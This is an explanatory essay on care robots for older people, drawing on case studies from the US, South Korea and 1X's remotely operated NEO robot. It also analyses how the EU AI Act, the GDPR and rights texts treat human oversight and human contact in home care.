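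Robbie spends much of the day at a charging station. Several times a day it rolls out to lead Brian through an exercise video or remind him about meals, water, medicines and his evening routine. When he goes into the bathroom, it prompts him to wash. The standard model, which costs nearly $30,000, also has a gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw.

A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs the pilot with funding from the US National Institute on Aging. The couple keep Robbie's programmed care routine on their wall, so both can see what the robot will do. Brian, who used to forget to wash, says it almost set him free. Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave him for long. Now she goes to the shop herself, and she says she can go to a mahjong game because "Robbie's gonna take care of him".

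Sajay Arthanat, an occupational therapist at the university, says the goal is to complement human caregivers, not replace them, according to GOOD's *A dementia patient and his wife got their lives back*. This may be true over the whole week, since Brenda still does most of the caring, but the robot does replace her during the mahjong game. I see no reason to object to that, because Brenda gets an afternoon with friends and Brian gets prompts he welcomes from something other than his wife.

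Escalation matters more when Brenda is out. When she is at home, she can step in if Brian ignores a prompt or becomes confused. The Los Angeles Times story doesn't mention anyone who would do this while she is away, and although the robot can hold a water bottle, it can't lift Brian if he falls. Help from a neighbour might be enough, but someone has to arrange it before the first game.

### Companion robots in South Korea

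In South Korea, support schemes have given AI companion robots to older people who live alone. A writer with the pen name 변한다 (Byeonhanda), who is also a qualified social worker and care worker, travelled around the country to meet 40 older people with these robots. Some received only one or two phone calls a week, and some spent whole days without speaking.

A woman in the port city of Mokpo said people call you mad if you talk to yourself, but she could talk to the robot, and it felt like living. Others looked after their robots. A former foster mother who had cared for more than 100 children called hers her daughter and worried that its legs were too soft for it to walk. Another owner, who had run a sewing factory, designed clothes for hers.

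These accounts complicate the objection that robots deceive people. The factory owner was using a skill she had practised for years, and she did not need to believe anything false about the robot to enjoy it. The foster mother's case is less clear, because she may have been playing along or truly worried about the legs.

Other people refused the robot. One returned it because it talked too much and was noisy, and another asked why anyone should sit and talk to a doll. The network connection was poor in a semi-basement flat, and some robots could not understand a dialect or unclear speech. 변한다 argues that people must be able to give a robot back, and some evidently could.

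A team leader at a welfare centre in Seoul may be the most useful person in the account. When he delivers a robot, he lets the owner use it freely for about a week, then introduces the functions that seem to suit that person, rather than explaining every function at the start. When he visits, he can say that he has come to see how the robot is doing, which makes it easy to start talking. As in the Guardian study, the robot gives people something to talk about, and here it also gives a professional a reason to visit.

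변한다 also raises the opposite concern, that people will decide they can visit less because there is a robot. The interviews don't show whether this has happened, or who receives an alert if an owner stops answering. The alert matters a great deal to someone who gets one phone call a week, because a robot with no person to respond to its alerts could talk with her every morning and still not get her help if she fell.

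One wife did not need conversation. She had looked after her husband, who could hardly walk, until her own back needed treatment and she had to put him in a nursing hospital. She said she would have kept him at home if he had only been able to get to the toilet.

### Why a comparison group matters

Over two weeks, an older person in the Dutch part of the Guardian study received three visits from researchers and a phone call. As in the staff-led PARO sessions, this attention may have helped as much as the robot did. The Hong Kong participants also had training, an interview, and home visits from the technical team when things went wrong.

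Other events can have the same effect. If the nursing home in Hong Kong had let the 76-year-old woman see her husband during those two weeks, she would probably have felt better, and Ka Ka might have got the credit.

The people in these cases were also more likely than most to do well with a robot. Care organisations chose Guardian participants who could manage an interview. Brenda Marquis had written to a robotics professor herself, and reporters have little reason to visit a couple who don't use their robot. The Guardian researchers were also evaluating their own project's system. The accounts may still be accurate, but it is hard to tell from them how often a similar household would have a similar experience.

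Failures are easier to learn from, because a single case of a tablet losing its connection is enough to show that this can happen and can frighten the owner. Finding out how often it happens takes a larger study.

### A stranger at the controls

With home humanoids, the human in the loop may be a stranger who can see inside the home. The American company 1X has taken orders since October 2025 for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid 168 cm tall. It is designed for housekeeping rather than care, but an older person might well want it to tidy up or fetch things. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default. If it does not know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert", a remote operator who guides it through the work and helps it learn.

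SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a detailed Czech account, explains the rules for these sessions. The operator is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. Each of the company's safeguards leaves the household with something to manage.

| 1X's safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The owner schedules the session, then admits the operator by voice or phone | The owner may be a daughter who agrees on her mother's behalf |
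| Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected | A resident with memory loss may forget what the colour means |
| Software blurs people in the picture | The operator can still see letters on the table and dishes in the sink |
| The owner can mark rooms that the robot may not enter | The robot cannot help in those rooms either |

The Jerusalem Post reports that the software blurs figures, but The Robot Report, a trade publication, mentions only faces. If only faces are blurred, the body of someone who walks in half-dressed would still be visible. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, concedes that a security breach is always possible. He expects people who buy NEO in 2026 to share data from their homes so that the company can improve the robot, though SMARTmania reports that sharing is optional.

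How often NEO will need an operator is uncertain. In October 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter spent a day with the robot at the company's headquarters, and an operator controlled everything it did, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even then, it took over a minute to fetch water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Børnich admitted that people would do most of the work remotely at first. He has since said that NEO will handle most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well at first. 1X has not specified which functions will work without help at launch, according to OODA Loop.

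In the autumn of 2026, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described NEO's deliveries as company plans, not evidence of widespread use. It also reports the best recent sign of progress, which came from a rival company, Figure. In 30 homes that were new to them, Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds. A similar model without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Figure reported these results itself, and a robot that fails almost half the time will still need someone to finish the job.

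Remote operation satisfies neither supporters of human contact nor people who want privacy. An employee steers the robot from another city and may never speak to the resident, but can look around the living room. A human cleaner also sees letters left on the table, but the resident can see the cleaner, get to know her and notice when she leaves.

A familiar operator might be more acceptable. Owners can also control NEO from anywhere with a phone and a headset, so the 84-year-old woman's daughter could tidy her mother's kitchen from 200 km away, perhaps chatting with her as she did. The mother would still need a say in when her daughter may look into her home.

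Remote operation does not save much labour either. An operator who needs two minutes to fold a shirt is doing more work than a person in the room would. Remote operation does save travel and give access to workers who live elsewhere. A piece in The Robot Report argued that 1X should embrace remote operation and let people work through robots in homes, hotels and elder care facilities. That could help in a rural area with no care workers nearby, but someone would still spend working hours on each resident.

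### Setup, repairs and checking

The other robots also needed help from people who would not appear in a demonstration. Most of the homes in the Guardian study had no stable Wi-Fi, so the researchers installed mobile hotspots. In Hong Kong, the team entered each person's favourite songs and medical appointments, trained the users and ran a telephone hotline.

| Deployment | Setting | Setup and repairs | Checking and follow-up |
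|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Private homes | Researchers | Care workers and relatives wrote reminders, and care workers verified that clients followed them |
| Ka Ka | Three private homes and a retirement village | Researchers | Relatives helped explore the robot and solve problems |
| Speaking Memories | Dementia-care sites | Researchers | Caregivers and relatives supplied the life stories |
| Robbie | Private home | University laboratory | Brenda Marquis, when she is at home |
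| Korean companion robots | Private homes | Welfare staff introduce the robot; payment for repairs is uncertain once support ends | Welfare staff, in the example from Seoul |
| NEO | Planned for private homes | 1X | 1X employees, in sessions that the owner schedules and admits |

Some Guardian participants were unhappy when the team took the robot away, but had it stayed after the researchers left, somebody would have had to keep the tablet charged and the hotspot working. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that relatives often end up doing this work. A robot that a family buys to reduce its work may therefore save a son some time checking on meals but leave him with technical tasks such as resetting passwords. 변한다 raises a similar concern about care workers, reporting that companies introduced new systems that left the old work in place and added data entry.

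The hidden work need not take much time. Suppose each robot in the agency with 1,000 homes needs one 40-minute repair trip every three months. The whole agency would spend about seven hours a day on repairs. A three-minute call to every home each day, to ask whether the resident has really taken her pills, would take 50 hours. Because checking on people would take far more time than repairing robots, an agency under pressure would be tempted to drop the calls first. Together, the two jobs would still take much less time than the 1,000 hours a day needed for two half-hour visits to each home, so the hidden work would not cancel the savings in labour.

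Fixing a robot can still take a care worker's time away from care. If the 84-year-old woman's robot loses its connection, her daughter can only talk her through the settings by phone, which is hard because her mother has memory loss. The next person to visit is the care worker, who may spend ten minutes of a half-hour visit on the robot unless the agency pays for that time separately or sends someone else to repair it.

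## What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to the harm it could do, sets detailed requirements for human supervision of "high-risk" systems. Many care robots fall outside that category, and the requirements concern people's control over the machine rather than their contact with the person it cares for. Texts that do support human contact are vaguer, and several are not legally binding.

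### What a supervisor must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The company may build oversight tools into the system, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Either way, the supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
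- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Article 14 does not require a human in the loop in the strict sense, where a person approves each action. A nurse using a fall detector might need to know that it often misses soft falls, and be able to send someone even when the software rates an event as harmless. A robot that supports someone as she walks needs a more careful design, because a stop button that simply cut the power could let her fall.

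The duty has gaps. The article does not spell out whether monitoring for faults requires more than an alarm screen. A regulator could decide that it does, since a missed fall triggers no alarm, and require regular test signals from quiet homes, for example. The company only has to enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias. It does not have to show that they catch the machine's errors, and a warning in a manual may change little.

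Under Article 26 of the Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. But neither article specifies how often these people should check the system, how many homes one person may supervise, or whether they must meet the residents.

### Which care robots count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it does.

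The product route applies if the AI is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices are the clearest case. All but the simplest need an outside assessment, according to *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act's wording seems to exempt the simplest devices, but Osborne Clarke argues that makers of medical software cannot use self-certification to avoid high-risk status. Whether something is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker gives it. A bed sensor sold to monitor people with Parkinson's disease probably is one, while the same sensor sold as a household alarm may not be.

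A 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Omnibus, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that software used only for convenience or general assistance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A robot's recipe suggestions would not count, but its pill reminders might, since a wrong prompt could lead to a double dose. Even then, the robot itself would also have to be a product that requires an outside assessment.

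A non-medical robot that drives around or lifts things will usually be machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The exact oversight rules for a housekeeping robot like NEO will depend on those additions. The Omnibus also clarifies that a robot is not high-risk just because an outside body must check its radio for interference.

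The other route is a list of uses. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples that help classify several functions of a care robot. The table covers only this route, so a function marked "no" could still be high-risk if the robot is a medical device.

| What the software does | High-risk through a listed use? | Reason |
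|---|---|---|
| Converses without analysing emotion in the voice or face | No | The list does not include AI companions as such |
| Infers sadness from the sound of someone's voice | Yes | This is emotion recognition from biometric data |
| Notices that someone is in pain | Not as emotion recognition | Pain is a physical state |
| Infers the stage of a disease from how someone walks | Yes | It sorts people by health, using biometric data |
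| Detects a fall and messages a daughter | Probably not | It does not decide when or where to send emergency services |
| Decides by itself to send an ambulance | Probably yes | It dispatches an emergency service |
| Flags urgent emergency calls for a human call-taker | Yes | It classifies emergency calls, even though a person decides |

Software that monitors for slow decline by inferring illness from someone's walk could therefore face stricter rules than a simple fall alarm. A companion that responds to emotion in an older person's voice could also face stricter rules than one that responds only to words. Speaking Memories, which reads emotion in people's faces and voices, would probably count as high-risk if a company sold it in the EU.

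Software that ranks alarms at a private care agency is harder to classify. The listed use covers emergency services and the triage of emergency patients, and each country decides which organisations provide emergency services. An agency that sends a care worker to help someone up after a fall may not count as one.

The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, so a company cannot avoid that status simply by adding a nurse who reviews the results. A person's role can help show that the AI does only a narrow or preparatory task, which may exempt it unless the system profiles people. A company also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting the software into parts that work together for a high-risk purpose.

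### When the duties begin

According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Until the applicable date, no company has to meet Article 14 for a home care robot.

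Some robots will be exempt for much longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An older woman could therefore receive a new robot in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14, because the model was first sold in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies that update their AI every few weeks may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

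### When software decides about someone's care

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A pill reminder would not normally qualify, but a decision to reduce care might.

Suppose a care agency's software uses the robot's data to score an 84-year-old woman as low-risk, then cancels her evening visits without human review. Losing half her visits would plausibly be a significant effect. Having a manager approve every recommendation without looking at it might not change the legal position. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, and a care score that managers always follow looks similar.

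The agency could still automate the decision if it were necessary for a contract with the woman, if a law allowed it or if she explicitly consented. But the robot's data would probably include information about her health, in which case only her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest would be enough. If she consented, she could still give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. As her memory got worse, she might need help to use these rights or to understand what she was agreeing to.

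It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a robot that calls nobody after a fall because the woman said "okay." The consequences could be severe, but the agency could argue that she made the decision herself.

The AI Act also lists AI as high-risk when a public authority, or a company acting for it, uses it to decide who is eligible for essential public services. Software that assesses people for publicly funded home care would therefore need human oversight. Both laws can give a person a role in the decision to cut visits, but neither prevents that person from cutting them.

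The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Texts that support human contact

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities comes closest of any binding text to protecting human contact. Article 19 protects the right to live independently and be included in the community, and obliges states to give people access to support services that help prevent isolation. Bennett, McDonald and colleagues (2017) apply the convention to dementia care in *Assistive technologies for people with dementia*. They think technology may help people stay at home, but find it unclear whether it will broaden their social lives.

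The convention also supports some of the arguments for minimal involvement. Article 22 protects privacy wherever a person lives, and Article 12 requires respect for the will and preferences of people with cognitive impairments. But the convention sets no minimum number of visits, and it binds states, so a woman whose agency stopped her visits would usually have to rely on her own country's law.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises older people's right to live with dignity and independence and to take part in social life. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that not every private business decision can be challenged under the Charter. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them.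 A public care provider could include the loss of caregivers' visits in that assessment, but the assessment would not oblige it to prevent that loss.

Non-binding texts are more direct. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament called human contact a fundamental aspect of care and warned that replacing people with robots could dehumanise it. The Parliament also accepted that robots could support staff and do some care tasks. That year, a report by the UN Independent Expert on the rights of older persons advised governments to take a human rights-based approach to care robots.

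Guidance on AI in social care can also address problems that the AI Act's oversight rules leave out. In *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, research director at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, calls access to compassionate human support crucial. She warns that people may lose this access if policymakers and care providers treat technology as the answer to staff shortages and loneliness without also investing in human support. Her article is expert opinion and has no legal force.

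She also wants more training for care workers and family caregivers, because they will see the technology's benefits and harms first. Under this approach, caregivers would do some of the supervision as well as provide human contact. But care workers in Oxford's project on generative AI in social care feared heavier workloads and unpaid hours spent learning new systems. An agency that relies on them to supervise robots would need to pay for that time.

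| Text | Which human role it protects | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Supervision | Companies that provide high-risk systems, once the duties begin |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of some decisions | Organisations that make the decisions, already |
| UN disability convention | Inclusion in the community, which can support contact | States that have joined |
| EU Charter | Social participation, which can support contact | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law |
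| European Parliament's 2017 resolution | Contact | Nobody |
| UN Independent Expert's 2017 report | Older people's rights in general | Nobody |
| Emmer De Albuquerque Green's article | Contact, and training for caregivers | Nobody |

### The four designs under these rules

Suppose the 84-year-old woman's robot is high-risk, the legal duties have taken effect, and a home care agency uses the robot. Two daily visits that include checks could meet the oversight rules if the care worker, or a colleague who supports her, has the training and tools to correct the robot. Reading the log together would not be enough if neither could tell that the fall detector had stopped working.

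A care worker sees the woman twice a day, but these visits do not count as oversight if nobody monitors the robot for faults or can override it. Without that oversight, the arrangement could break the rules.

Remote monitoring could meet the oversight rules in Article 14 while leaving an older woman without visitors. A trained nurse could read the data each morning, know the detector's weaknesses, overrule it and stop the robot remotely, without ever meeting or speaking to the woman.

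The robot-alone design is less certain to comply. Oversight only has to be proportionate, so a regulator might accept staff who respond to alarms, as long as someone also notices when the robot malfunctions. If the robot is not high-risk, Article 14 does not apply, and the AI Act would not require the agency to assign anyone to supervise the robot while she is alone with it.

If her daughter buys the robot herself, the Act's duties for users do not apply, because they do not cover personal, non-professional use. The company would still have to provide oversight tools for a high-risk robot, but nobody would have to use them.

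If software alone ended the woman's visits, Article 22 of the GDPR might entitle her to a human review. That article would not normally apply if a manager considered her case properly and still ended the visits. Only national care law or a public body's contract to pay the agency could then protect the visits. The contract could, for example, require two half-hour visits a day whether or not the client has a robot.
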